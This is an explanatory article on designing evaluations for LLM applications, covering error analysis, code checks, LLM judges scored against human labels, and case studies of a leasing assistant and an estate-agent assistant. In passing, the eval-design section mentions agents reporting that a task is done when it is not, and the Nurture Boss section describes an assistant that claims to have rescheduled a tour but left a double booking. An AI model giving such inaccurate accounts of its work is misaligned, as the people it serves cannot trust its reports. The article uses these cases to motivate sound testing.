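# Building task-specific evals for LLM applications: reading data, writing tests and checking LLM judges against human raters

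## What a task-specific eval is

An eval, short for evaluation, is a repeatable test that gives an AI system an input and scores what the system does. A task-specific eval tests one application, for instance by checking whether a shop's support assistant cancels the right order or whether a clinic's note-taking tool keeps the "no" in "no sign of fracture". Such applications run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs generate text in response to written instructions, called prompts.

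Programmers usually test ordinary software by listing inputs and the exact outputs they expect. This works less well for an LLM application, which can phrase a correct answer in many ways, respond differently to the same input on two runs, and fail in ways its developers did not foresee. Developers have worked out other methods, and much of the published advice comes from consultants who sell courses and companies that sell models or testing tools. They base it mostly on their own projects, with a smaller body of research to check it against.

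### Product evals and model benchmarks

*What are AI Evals?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) distinguishes two common uses of the word "eval". A model benchmark compares general-purpose models on a shared set of problems, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond or the complex command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. A product eval measures whether one product does its job. It covers the whole product: the model, prompts, document retrieval, tools and surrounding code.

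Husain and Shankar, who teach a paid course on evals, use an order-cancellation agent as their example in an account last revised in September 2026. An agent is an LLM application that works in several steps by calling tools, which are functions in other software. When a customer asks to cancel the jacket she ordered on Monday, the agent has to look up her orders, pick the right one, call the cancellation tool, and wait for a success message before telling her that the order is cancelled. One product eval checks whether the agent selected the correct order, and another checks whether it waited for the tool before announcing the result. An agent can fail both even if its model has an excellent score on GPQA Diamond. The search tool may return an older jacket order first, or the prompt may not say what to do when a cancellation times out. The benchmark doesn't measure these problems because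 it has no connection to the shop's systems.

Some benchmarks come much closer to the task. *τ-bench* (2024) simulates a shop with an orders database, a written policy on returns and exchanges, and a second language model that plays the customer. The retail test set has 115 tasks, according to *Counsel* (2026), and the grading program compares the final state of the database with a known goal state. A good result on this benchmark is better evidence about a cancellation agent than a good result in physics. But it still reflects the simulated shop's tools and policy, so it helps more in choosing a model than in judging a finished product. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "frontier evals" of models and "contextual evals" of a particular workflow, and acknowledges that frontier evals cannot show everything that matters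 in a specific business.

Product teams seem to find broad benchmarks of little use for evaluating their own products. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), 19 practitioners described how they evaluate their products. Several consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none ran a broad benchmark suite on the product itself, and one called such suites "bordering on useless". Many teams also had no test set of their own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 agents in live or pilot use and found that 15 of the teams had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions. Teams in regulated fields had no public data to start from, and some spent months collecting and labelling their own. One supplier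 adapted its agent so heavily to each client that no standard set would fit. The interviews date from 2025, so the share of teams without a test set may have changed since.

### Traces, failure modes and graders

To test its product, a team needs traces. A trace is the full record of one interaction, including the user's messages, the tool calls, the data they returned, and the final output. In the jacket example, the trace would hold the customer's request, the search for her orders, the list it returned, the cancellation call with its order number, the tool's response, and the closing message.

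The trace may not show whether the agent did the job. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript (another name for the trace) from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of a conversation that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A cancellation eval that checks only the closing message would pass an agent that claimed to have cancelled something but hadn't.

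A failure mode is a specific, recurring way an application goes wrong, such as confirming a cancellation before the tool has succeeded. "Unhelpful" is too vague to be a failure mode, because two reviewers could apply it to different faults and an engineer would not know what to fix. Teams find failure modes through error analysis, which means reading real traces and counting the faults in them. Each eval checks for one failure mode, so a product usually needs several evals.

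Whatever scores the result is a grader, and graders come in three types: code, an LLM or a person.

A code check passes or fails an output by a fixed rule. After a test run, a short program can query the orders database and confirm that the jacket order is cancelled and every other order is unchanged. It can also read the trace and confirm that the tool's success message came before the closing message. Code checks are fast, cheap to run and give the same answer every time. They need no human labels, only a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail for each condition. But they are rigid, so a rule that searches the reply for "has been cancelled" will fail a good reply that says "I've cancelled it for you".

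An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score another system's output. It can handle questions that no simple rule settles, such as whether the agent explained the refund clearly or took the right tone with an angry customer. Each verdict costs more than a code check, and the same output can get different verdicts on different runs. Human work is the larger expense. *AI Evals*, the longer guide by Husain and Shankar, estimates that a judge needs more than 100 labelled examples, weekly maintenance, and coordination between developers, product managers and domain experts. Husain and Shankar base this estimate on their consulting and teaching, not on a controlled comparison, but it explains why they advise keeping judges for failures that persist after the obvious fixes.

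Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody has written a criterion for yet. Teams also use their verdicts, called human labels, as the standard for checking an LLM judge. But human review is slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree with one another. Many products also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from users, but a practitioner working on legal research told van der Maden and colleagues that this signal does not show which of several possible failures occurred.

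In practice, teams use human evaluation most. Of 31 practitioners who answered a survey question from Pan and colleagues about their deployed agents, 74% used human evaluation, 52% an LLM judge and 42% rule-based checks, with many using more than one. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the expertise that work such as customer support or compliance requires, which a syntactic check cannot capture. That is surely part of the reason, but the cancellation agent shows that a database lookup can check much of a task that seems delicate, so a team that starts with a judge may pay for labels it did not need.

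### What generic scores measure

Testing tools often come with ready-made scores meant to save a team this work. Some are ratings of "helpfulness" or "coherence" by a model or a person. Others measure how closely an output resembles a reference text. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes what these scores measure. ROUGE counts the words or phrases that the output and reference share. BERTScore compares their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Helpfulness ratings record whether a response seems helpful, often without any check that it is correct.

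Two replies could differ only in the order number, with one giving the number for the jacket and the other the number for a pair of boots. They would be equally polite and share nearly all their words, so their similarity scores would be almost the same. A rater judging helpfulness from the reply alone couldn't tell which order number was right.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much models damage documents while editing them. The number of changed characters is a poor measure of that damage, because changing 200 grams of butter to 800 alters one character and ruins the recipe, while changing 200 g to 0.2 kg alters more characters and does no harm. The researchers therefore wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares each part. Generic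 similarity measures and a general-purpose judge running on GPT 5.4 each accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these specialised scores. This comparison uses the researchers' own programs as the standard, not human ratings, but the butter example is a good reason to prefer the specialised scores.

Similarity scores sometimes track quality. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026), a variant of ROUGE correlated at 0.68 with a judge's scores for correctness (1 would be a perfect correlation, 0 none), while BERTScore on the same answers correlated at −0.11. On executive decision questions, *EuroExec* (2026) reports correlations with human experts' scores of only 0.37 for ROUGE and 0.27 for BLEU, another word-overlap measure. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 tied on both measures, though the experts rated them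 3.78, 3.57 and 3.30. How well a generic score tracks quality therefore varies from task to task, and a team can find out for its own task only by first collecting verdicts on correctness, which are more useful than the generic score.

Generic scores are still useful for deciding which traces to read. *AI Evals* allows them as exploration signals, so a team can sort thousands of traces by a similarity or helpfulness score and read the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, without treating a low score as proof of a failure. Embedding similarity is also directly useful in retrieval, where the task is to find text close in meaning to a query.

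### Comparing a judge with people

An LLM judge can miss a real failure or flag a good output. To measure both kinds of error, a team runs the judge on outputs that people have labeled and counts the four combinations of human label and judge verdict. In an example from *AI Evals*, people identify 10 failures and 100 good outputs, and the judge catches 8 of the failures and passes 95 of the good outputs.

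| | Human label: failure | Human label: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags a failure** | 8 (true positives) | 5 (false positives) | 13 |
| **Judge passes the output** | 2 (false negatives) | 95 (true negatives) | 97 |
| **Total** | 10 | 100 | 110 |

"Positive" here means a failure is present, as a positive medical test indicates disease. Some teams use "positive" to mean a pass, which swaps the first two rates below, so it helps to check the convention before comparing figures.

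- The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of human-labelled failures that the judge flags: 8 / 10 = 80%.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of human-labelled good outputs that the judge passes: 95 / 100 = 95%.
- Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are real failures: 8 / 13, or about 62%.
- Raw agreement is the share of all outputs on which judge and human give the same verdict: (8 + 95) / 110, or about 94%.

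Raw agreement is the most flattering of the four and the least useful alone. A "judge" that passed every output without reading it would agree with the human labels on 100 of the 110, or 91%, and would catch no failures at all. Its TPR of zero exposes it at once. (Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is another safeguard.)

Precision has a different trap, because it depends on how common failures are. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are failures. Then

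precision = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *p*)).

If the same judge, with the same TPR and TNR, grades 1,010 outputs of which 10 are failures, it still catches 8 but now raises 50 false alarms, so its precision drops to 8 / 58, or about 14%. It is easy to miss this drop when measuring precision on the labelled set. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* recommends a sample split evenly between passes and fails. That is sensible because it provides enough examples of both, but this judge's precision on such a sample would be 94%. A team that used that figure as a forecast would underestimate how many good outputs its reviewers would have to read.

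Which rate matters more depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a missed failure means a customer loses an order she wanted, the shop may accept many false alarms for a higher TPR. If its reviewers are already overloaded, it may accept a lower TPR to get fewer false alarms. The number of examples also matters, because with only 10 failures in the sample, one extra miss lowers the TPR by ten percentage points. *AI Evals* suggests 30 to 50 examples each of passes and failures for the final check, where possible.

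Teams usually start by reading traces from the application and naming the failures that recur. They then write a test for each failure worth tracking, using code where a fixed rule can detect the failure and an LLM judge where it cannot. Before relying on a judge, they compare its verdicts with human labels that were not used to design it.

*An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* also recommends writing evals before building a feature, as some programmers write tests before code. Husain and Shankar advise against this in most cases because developers cannot anticipate how an LLM application will fail, but they make an exception for constraints known in advance, such as a rule never to mention competitors. A shop knows before launch that its cancellation agent must not cancel the wrong order, so it can write a test for that in advance. But it will probably have to read some conversations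 to learn how customers describe the order they mean.

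## Nurture Boss: finding failures by reading conversations

The startup Nurture Boss makes an AI leasing assistant for apartment managers. The assistant answers questions from current and prospective tenants, shows available apartments and books tours. People can reach it by text message, email, voice or web chat. For a while, its developers would change a prompt, try a few inputs and release the new version if the answers looked good. They could not tell whether a change that fixed one conversation had made others worse.

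Hamel Husain, one of the two teachers of *AI Evals*, consulted for Nurture Boss and has used it as his main teaching example since. The fullest account is his *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (2025).

### The viewer and the date problem

The team began by reading traces in a commercial logging tool. This was slow, according to Husain's *A pragmatic guide to LLM evals for devs* (2025), because reviewers also needed the property's details and the client's preferences, which the tool did not show on the same screen. So the team spent a few hours building its own viewer with an AI coding assistant. The viewer showed each conversation on one screen, collapsed tool calls by default, and had a text box for notes. Reviewers could filter by channel or property, and the viewer counted the errors of each kind.

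Husain's field guide recommends much the same design for other teams, plus one-click buttons for marking examples correct or incorrect and keyboard shortcuts for moving between them. A spreadsheet is enough to start with. The guide states that teams with a well-designed viewer improve their products ten times faster, but offers no measurement to support the figure.

It also matters that the viewer shows each message as the customer saw it. The leasing assistant sometimes sent text messages in Markdown, which marks bold type with asterisks and links with square brackets. Phones show those symbols as they are, so a viewer that converted them into formatting would have hidden the fault from the reviewer.

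The founder, who knew the leasing business and also worked on the code, wrote notes on dozens of conversations. Date handling stood out as a problem. When users wrote things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now", the assistant failed 66% of the time.

The team then sorted the date failures by type, wrote tests for them and ran the tests on the assistant as they changed it. Vo (2025) reports in *Hamel Husain's Guide to AI Quality with Error Analysis and Claude Workflows* that one cause was the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation). It did not include the current date, so the assistant could not work out what date "tomorrow" meant. For the tests, the team listed many ways customers mention dates, with the right answer for each. If today is 28 August 2025, "two weeks from now" should produce 11 September 2025, which a short program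 can check. The success rate on dates rose from 33% to 95%.

These before-and-after figures come from people who took part in the work, one of whom sells a course in the method. Husain does not say how many date requests either percentage is based on. If there were 30 at the start, the true failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 49% to 81%. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise to 95% success unless the samples were tiny.

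More importantly, the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 66% came from real conversations, while the 95% may come from tests that the team wrote and then worked to pass. New customer requests could be harder. There was also no comparison team, and developers who did no systematic reading might have discovered the missing date from a single complaint. The case is good evidence that reading conversations can uncover a large, fixable fault, but weak evidence of how much better this works than other ways of finding faults.

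### From one message to a category

Husain and his co-teacher, Shreya Shankar, devote a chapter of *Evals for AI Engineers* (2026) to error analysis, the first part of a cycle of analysing, measuring and improving. A reviewer chooses a set of traces, writes a note on each one that went wrong, sorts the notes into groups and counts the notes in each group.

Vo describes a Nurture Boss trace that opens with this message from a customer: "Hello there. What's up to four month rent?" The customer may have wanted a lease of up to four months, or the total rent for four months. The assistant answered as if the question were about rent specials. The reviewer's note could read: "Should have asked follow-up questions because user intent was unclear."

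Writing such notes is called open coding, where "coding" is the social scientist's word for attaching labels to text. The notes are free text, and Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, suggest writing enough for a new employee to understand what happened. A note like "Bad answer" would be useless a day later, when the reviewer has to group it with similar notes. Husain and Shankar also ask for a pass or fail verdict on each conversation, which the team can reuse later as a human label.

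The reviewer notes failures without diagnosing them, because diagnosis takes time and is wasted on problems that turn out to be rare. The notes should cover anything that makes the product worse for the user, including faults unrelated to the model. *AI Evals* gives the example of a support agent that tells a customer an order has shipped but can't provide the tracking link because it has no way to fetch it.

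Reviewers usually note only the first failure in each trace. Later errors often follow from an earlier one and may disappear once the team fixes the cause. In the rent example, everything after the message followed from the assistant's first guess. Noting only the first failure also makes the review faster. In a podcast interview with Aakash, *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain estimates about 30 seconds per trace for someone who knows the product. At that rate, 100 traces would take 50 minutes, though Vo puts the Nurture Boss review at a few hours.

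Another trace from the same interview shows a drawback of the first-failure rule. A customer in California who was planning a move to Texas accepted the assistant's offer of a virtual tour. The property had no virtual tours, so the assistant had booked an in-person visit, and on the wrong day. When the customer pointed this out, the assistant replied that it had rescheduled the tour, but it had called the booking tool again without cancelling the first booking, which left her with two in-person tours in Texas.

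A reviewer who recorded only the first failure would note just the virtual tour. Husain also noted the failed rescheduling, and he was right to, because fixing either the virtual tour offers or the double-booking would leave the other. Rescheduling errors also tend to come late in a conversation, so a team that records only first failures will probably undercount them. *AI Evals* allows reviewers to tag every independent failure if they have time.

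Husain and Shankar want one person to do this reading, preferably the one who knows the users best, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a contract tool. In many companies that is the product manager. Having a single reader saves the team from arguing over every verdict, but that person's blind spots carry over into every test the team builds from the notes. For large organisations and products that span several fields, they recommend using several people and measuring how often the reviewers agree.

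### Grouping and counting

The next step, axial coding, turns the notes into a short list of failure modes. A language model can make a first attempt. For the leasing assistant, Husain exported his notes and asked a model to propose five or six categories. The prompt he used is on the Lenny's Podcast page for *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*.

Some of the categories the model suggested were poor, including "capability limitations", which Husain found too broad to act on, and one for problems with time. In the interview with Aakash, Shankar said she would not know what to look for if asked to label traces with "temporal issues", whereas "date formatting error" would be clear. Husain rewrote the categories by hand, then had a model assign each note to one of them. He corrected the assignments, sometimes changing the category and sometimes the note. He later said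 he should have included "none of the above", because notes assigned to it point to a category the reviewer has missed. Husain and Shankar advise using fewer than ten categories.

The note on the rent message would fit Vo's category of follow-up failures, where the assistant did not respond properly to a user's question. It could also fit "conversation flow", a wider category that Husain uses elsewhere for missing context and awkward replies.

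A spreadsheet is enough for counting. In the interview, Husain describes finding about 40 errors in 100 traces. In the field guide's tally for Nurture Boss, three categories accounted for more than 60% of all problems: conversation flow, failures to hand the customer over to a human, and rescheduling.

That 60% is a share of the problems found, while the 66% for dates is a share of the times the assistant had to handle a date. A team needs both kinds of figure. If only one customer in twenty mentioned a date, a 66% failure rate would affect about 3% of conversations, and another problem might deserve attention first. Severity also matters, and neither figure measures it. A failed handover may be rarer than an awkward reply but do far more damage, for instance when the customer is disputing a bill.

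Not every category of failure needs an eval. For example, an instruction in the prompt might be enough to keep Markdown out of text messages. The founder of Nurture Boss found so many such problems that his team spent several weeks fixing them before he wrote evals.

### Why the categories come last

Husain argues that starting from a ready-made list of faults, such as hallucination (stating things that are false) and toxicity, misses the faults peculiar to a product. He calls this the top-down approach. It could save time, but a standard list would not include "books a second tour when asked to move the first", and a reviewer checking for toxicity may well pass a conversation with that fault because it is polite. Reviewers also revise their idea of a good answer as they read (Shankar and her co-authors call this criteria drift), so a list fixed on the first day would reflect what they thought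 before they had read many conversations.

The approach comes from grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in the 1960s as a way to build a theory from interviews and field notes instead of testing an existing one. Developers mostly use "axial coding" to mean sorting items into categories, whereas social scientists use it to mean working out how categories relate to one another, for example as cause and consequence. The name "error analysis" comes from machine-learning engineers' older practice of going through a model's mistakes and tallying them.

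Choosing failure categories involves more judgment than Husain's advice to reviewers to "let the data speak for itself" suggests. His field guide describes its category of "rescheduling problems" as trouble with dates, while the scheduling category in Vo's account of the same product covers rescheduling requests that created a second tour. An assistant can understand "tomorrow" correctly and still leave the old booking in place, so a test made of date phrases would catch only the first fault. The assistant could score 95% on that test while double-booking every customer who rescheduled. Rereading the notes in a category before writing a test for it can show whether they describe one fault or two.

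### Choosing which conversations to read

A product with thousands of conversations a day produces far more traces than anyone can read. *AI Evals* compares five ways of choosing which ones to read, and each tends to miss something.

| Method | Which traces it selects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any trace, with equal probability | Rare failures, if the batch is small |
| Clustering | Some from each group of similar traces | Differences that the grouping ignores |
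| Extreme values | The longest, the slowest, those with most tool calls | Failures in conversations of ordinary length and speed |
| Classifier flags | Those that an existing eval or another model marks as likely failures | Kinds of failure the classifier does not know |
| User complaints | Those with negative feedback | Problems that users do not notice or report |

The customer with two tours thanked the assistant, so a search through complaints would probably have missed her. Clustering by topic might have put her conversation among the successful bookings. The surest way to find similar cases is to search for conversations with two calls to the booking tool, but nobody would think of that search before reading the first case. This is a good reason to start with random or clustered samples before moving to targeted ones, as *AI Evals* advises, while keeping some random traces in every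 batch.

Random traces are also the only ones that give a fair estimate of how common a failure is. If a team searches for double bookings and finds 20 in a batch of 25 traces, those 20 are useful examples, but the team can't tell from them how often the assistant double-books.

### How many to read, and when to stop

In 2025 Husain and Shankar told reviewers to read about 100 traces. By September 2026 *AI Evals* had divided the work between the reviewer and an AI agent. The reviewer first annotates at least 30 traces unaided, because early suggestions from the agent can bias reviewers, who may then overlook problems that only someone familiar with the product would recognise. The agent then searches the rest of a varied pool of about 100 traces for similar failures, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

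Reviewers stop reading when new traces no longer reveal new failure modes or change the existing ones, a point qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. The minimum is 100 traces, and a reviewer who is still learning should keep reading.

A sample can reach saturation and still miss some types of failure. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of all conversations, a random sample of *n* conversations has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of containing no example of it.

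| How common the failure is | Chance of missing it in 30 traces | Chance of missing it in 100 traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 conversations | 4% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 20 | 21% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 37% |

So reading 100 traces will almost certainly reveal the faults that customers run into every day, but may well miss one that affects a customer in a hundred. A varied pool of traces may do somewhat better than a random one. The team should write a test for any rare fault that would be very harmful, such as giving out another tenant's personal details, even if nobody has seen it happen.

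The results also go out of date. *AI Evals* recommends repeating the analysis after any significant change, such as a new model or a rewritten prompt, with at least 100 fresh traces each time. Husain and Shankar typically see teams do this every two to four weeks, and they suggest reading 10 to 20 unusual traces a week in between. These amounts are also based on their own experience, and they call the guide's advice "sharp opinions". The arithmetic above gives some support to the figure of 100 for common faults, but the figure of 30 has less support.

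### Inputs for a product without users

A new product has no conversations to read, so the developers can use it heavily themselves, ask friends to try it, and have a language model write synthetic inputs, which are messages from imaginary users. If the model is simply asked for test questions, it tends to produce bland, repetitive ones, so *AI Evals* recommends building them from dimensions, the ways real requests are likely to differ.

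For a recipe app, the dimensions might be dietary restriction, cuisine and complexity. The developers write roughly 20 combinations by hand, such as vegan, Italian and multi-step. A model adds more combinations, then uses a separate prompt to turn each one into a message. Separating the two steps keeps the wording from becoming repetitive. The developers run the messages through the complete product and read the resulting traces as they would read real ones.

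Four features, four situations and four types of user already give 64 combinations. You can generate all of them and have a model remove those that make no sense, which ensures that unusual combinations are included. The model can instead propose combinations directly. These are more realistic, but the model tends to leave out rare ones, so this method suits products where most combinations would be impossible.

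The model should write only the users' messages, not the ideal replies, because those would carry over its own mistakes. Husain's field guide also recommends using real data in the messages, such as property listings and free appointment times, and checking that each message creates the situation it is meant to test, for example that a search meant to find no apartments really finds none.

Such checks are easy to neglect. *AI Evals* turns the combination of vegan, Italian and multi-step into a request for a dairy-free lasagna that the user can prepare the day before. But a dairy-free lasagna can contain beef, so an app could answer the request correctly without the developers learning how it handles vegan diets.

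Synthetic inputs cannot show how common a failure is, since the developers decided how many messages of each kind to create. They are also least reliable where mistakes are hardest to spot, such as in legal and medical documents, in languages and dialects with little written material, and for groups of users whom the model portrays mostly through stereotypes. Husain's field guide is more favorable to synthetic data and reports that many companies keep using it after real users arrive. That seems reasonable for testing a known fault that seldom occurs in real traffic. But synthetic data is a poor substitute for real messages when developers are looking for unknown faults, because a model asked to write as an apartment hunter is unlikely to produce "What's up to four month rent?" Husain and Shankar advise comparing synthetic messages with real ones as soon as there are any. If privacy rules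 restrict access to real conversations, they recommend first finding customers who agree to share theirs, or removing personal details from real traces, and using synthetic data only when neither is possible.

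## Rechat: turning known failures into code checks

The date tests at Nurture Boss dealt with one fault. Rechat wrote hundreds of tests for Lucy, the AI assistant in its software for estate agents. Estate agents use the software to manage contacts, search property listings, send marketing emails and track appointments. With Lucy, they can type a request instead of clicking through menus.

Lucy began as a prototype running on GPT-3.5 that was slow and constantly made mistakes, according to *How to Construct Domain Specific LLM Evaluation Systems*, a talk by Emil Sedgh, Rechat's chief technology officer, and Husain, its consultant. Better prompts brought quick progress, but then Lucy stopped improving. As at Nurture Boss, the developers judged each new prompt by a few tries, and a change that fixed one task was likely to break another. They didn't know whether Lucy succeeded 50% or 80% of the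 time. Husain's *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (2024) reports that the prompts also kept growing as developers added instructions for special cases. That probably made matters worse, since an instruction meant for one task can affect the others.

### One feature, several scenarios

Rechat started with assertions, which are lines of code that report a failure when a condition, such as "the search returned one listing", is false. To decide which assertions to write, the team divided Lucy into features and each feature into scenarios.

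One feature lets an estate agent search for listings, such as homes in San Jose with more than three bedrooms for under $2 million. The model turns the request into a database query, and the test counts the results. Husain gives three scenarios, each with a request and an assertion. The last column adds a fault that each assertion could catch.

| Scenario | Assertion | Example of a fault it could catch |
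|---|---|---|
| One listing matches | Number of results = 1 | The query leaves out a condition and returns extra homes |
| Several listings match | Number of results > 1 | The query adds a condition nobody asked for and returns nothing |
| No listing matches | Number of results = 0 | The query ignores the price limit and returns homes the client can't afford |

Counting results is a weak test by itself, because a search in the wrong city might also return several listings and pass the second row. Husain calls the table an oversimplified illustration, and a team could make the test stricter by comparing the results with a list of the correct homes. Both versions need a test database that doesn't change, because one new listing in San Jose could turn a single match into two even if Lucy hasn't changed.

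Some assertions apply to every feature, such as one that checks replies for UUIDs. Each record in Rechat's database has a UUID, a long identifier such as 9b1deb4d-3b7d-4bad-9bdd-2b0d7b3dcb6d. The model receives it with the rest of the record and may copy it into a reply, where it means nothing to the user, even though the prompt includes an instruction not to. The check first deletes any text inside double curly braces, presumably because the app replaces that text before the user sees it. It then searches the reply for 32 hexadecimal digits in hyphenated groups of 8, 4, 4, 4 and 12.

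Other assertions checked for emails that Lucy failed to send, invalid placeholders in its messages, and details it repeated unnecessarily. The team wrote these after seeing the failures in real traces, and kept adding more as users ran into new failures.

### Creating a contact and finding it again

Rechat tests contacts with pairs of instructions. The first might tell Lucy to create a contact for John Smith with his email address, phone number and street address, and the second might ask for his email address. The test passes only if the second instruction retrieves exactly one record.

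If the search returns no contacts, Lucy either didn't save the contact or couldn't find it. If it returns two, Lucy may have saved the contact twice or searched too broadly. The count doesn't show whether saving or searching failed, so a developer still has to read the trace. The test also needs to delete the John Smith contact afterwards, or the next run will find two contacts with that name.

The test would still pass if Lucy created a single record but swapped two digits of the phone number. The 2026 guidance in *AI Evals* describes a stricter check for the same task, in which code searches the database for exactly one record with the requested details. That would catch the wrong phone number, but it wouldn't test whether Lucy can find the contact again, so an assistant that creates and finds contacts needs both tests.

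Rechat had an LLM write the instruction pairs, 50 at a time. In the prompt's example pair, the first instruction creates a contact called "John", but the second refers to "John Smith". Lucy could follow the first instruction correctly and still fail the test because of this mistake. Husain's published examples of the generated pairs use the full name both times, but a team should still read a few generated tests before blaming the assistant for failing them.

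Rechat used continuous integration to run its tests automatically whenever developers changed the code. It recorded the results in Metabase, an analytics tool it already used, where one chart shows a particular error becoming rarer after a fix. Sedgh said that the success rate rose rapidly once the team worked this way and that the project had seemed impossible without it, but neither he nor Husain gives an overall success rate from before or after. Lucy left beta testing in July 2025, after two years by the company's count, according to Inman's *Meet Lucy, an AI assistant that's all about empowering agents* (2025). The launch suggests that Lucy became good enough to sell, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tests.

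### Three levels of evaluation

Husain divides evaluation into three levels, from cheapest to most expensive. Level 1 consists of code checks, which he often runs whenever the code changes.

Level 2 is review by people and LLM judges, which he runs on a regular schedule. It covers what assertions can't check, such as whether an email Lucy drafted suits the client. Rechat built its own viewer, which showed reviewers each trace's feature and scenario, whether the request came from a real user or a model, and the matching database record. Reviewers could also correct Lucy's final reply, because many failures were small slips in wording or format, and the team used the corrected replies as training data.

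Level 3 is A/B testing, which Husain keeps for significant changes to fairly mature products. An A/B test could show whether estate agents get more done with a new version of Lucy. Anthropic warns that such tests take days or weeks, need enough users, and reveal little about why one version did better. If 80% of users completed a task with the old version and 85% with the new one, Rechat would need about 900 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

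The levels describe cost and frequency, not the order in which to do the work. Husain recommends writing a good portion of the code checks before building judges. But he also tells developers who can't think of assertions to look at their traces, so some of the Level 2 reading has to come before the Level 1 tests.

Programmers normally expect ordinary software to pass all its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single functions, but Husain doesn't expect this of an LLM application. He calls the pass rate a product decision that depends on which failures the company will tolerate. Rechat might release a version of Lucy that sometimes misreads an unusual search request, since the user can see the results and rephrase. It would be much less willing to release one that sometimes emails the wrong client.

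Random variation is another reason to accept a pass rate below 100%. If Lucy had a 99% chance of passing each of 300 independent tests, it would pass all of them in only about 5% of runs. A rule that blocked a release after any single failure would therefore block nearly all releases, even those that changed nothing. Rerunning a failed test several times helps distinguish an occasional failure from a real regression.

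*AI Evals* suggests that a pass rate of 70% may indicate a better set of tests than 100%, because tests that the product always passes are probably too easy. That is reasonable for tests meant to guide improvement, but 70% would be far too low for the identifier check, where each failure shows a customer a meaningless string of characters. A team therefore needs a separate target for each kind of failure.

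### Fix the prompt, write a check or build a judge

Adding an instruction to the prompt may be enough to fix a failure, as with the Markdown in Nurture Boss's text messages. *AI Evals* points out that teams often find their assistant ignoring preferences that the prompt never mentioned, such as a preference for short replies. If the failure continues once the prompt is clear, the team can write a test for it, in code where possible.

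Rechat had already told the model to leave identifiers out, but a model doesn't follow every instruction every time, so a prompt fix can still need a check. This one takes only a few lines of code. Removing the identifiers from the data before the model receives it might be a more thorough fix. That would work for a simple search, but Lucy may need the identifier when a user asks it to edit the record.

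Husain, in *Hamel's Blog*, gives two failures of a property assistant that need different tests. If the assistant suggests a viewing at an unavailable time, code can catch the error by checking the calendar. If it confuses types of client, for instance by writing to a luxury buyer in a chatty tone, a person has to judge the wording. An LLM judge can take over only after people have labelled examples for it.

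*AI Evals* now recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure mode, with at least 50 passes and 50 failures when a team is aligning a judge with its reviewers. If the chatty tone appears in 5% of emails, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 random emails to find 50 failures. Targeted searches shorten the work, but a judge still makes sense only for a failure that the team expects to work on repeatedly, because it lets developers compare ten versions of a prompt without reading all the emails ten times. If one new instruction fixes the failure for good, the team will have little use for the labels.

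In their talk, Husain and Sedgh warn against turning to LLM judges too early. Husain says that when he looks closely at the data, he can often find plenty of failures that assertions will catch. His evidence is his own consulting work, but the advice takes little effort to try. Code checks won't cover everything, and other developers also seem to combine them with other kinds of evaluation. *Testing the Untestable* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 reports by university students who had built LLM applications, and found that testing the applications took both conventional reasoning about the code and evaluation of the system's behaviour.

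Rechat also had failures that better prompts couldn't fix. Lucy had to mix ordinary sentences with buttons and other interface elements, ask the user for missing information, and carry out requests that needed five or six tools. The team got these working reliably only by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. The tests could also filter bad examples out of the training data. Sedgh said putting examples in the prompt had never been enough, even with the newer models of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, so it makes sense for a team today to try prompting before assuming it needs fine-tuning.

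### Keeping the tests useful

A code check can be wrong, so each of its conditions needs passing and failing examples. Rechat's identifier check should pass a reply that has no identifier or has one inside double curly braces. It should fail a reply with an identifier in the middle of a sentence, in upper or lower case. Writing these examples also exposes gaps, such as identifiers printed without hyphens, which the check would miss. The team can then decide whether that is likely enough to matter.

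The check needs no correct answer, so Rechat could also run it on live conversations. If it found an identifier, the app could have the model rewrite the reply before the user saw it. A check used this way must almost never raise a false alarm, because each one delays or blocks a good reply. The listing counts are harder to use on live traffic because nobody has worked out in advance how many homes should match. *AI Evals* advises keeping a small set of chosen examples, often 100 or more, to run before each release, and adding new failures from live traffic.

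Managers will want one number that summarizes hundreds of checks. *AI Evals* suggests the pass-all rate, the share of examples that pass every check. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* recommends the same rule for combining judges that each assess one quality. It favors separate judges because a single judge of five or ten qualities is hard to correct when it makes mistakes.

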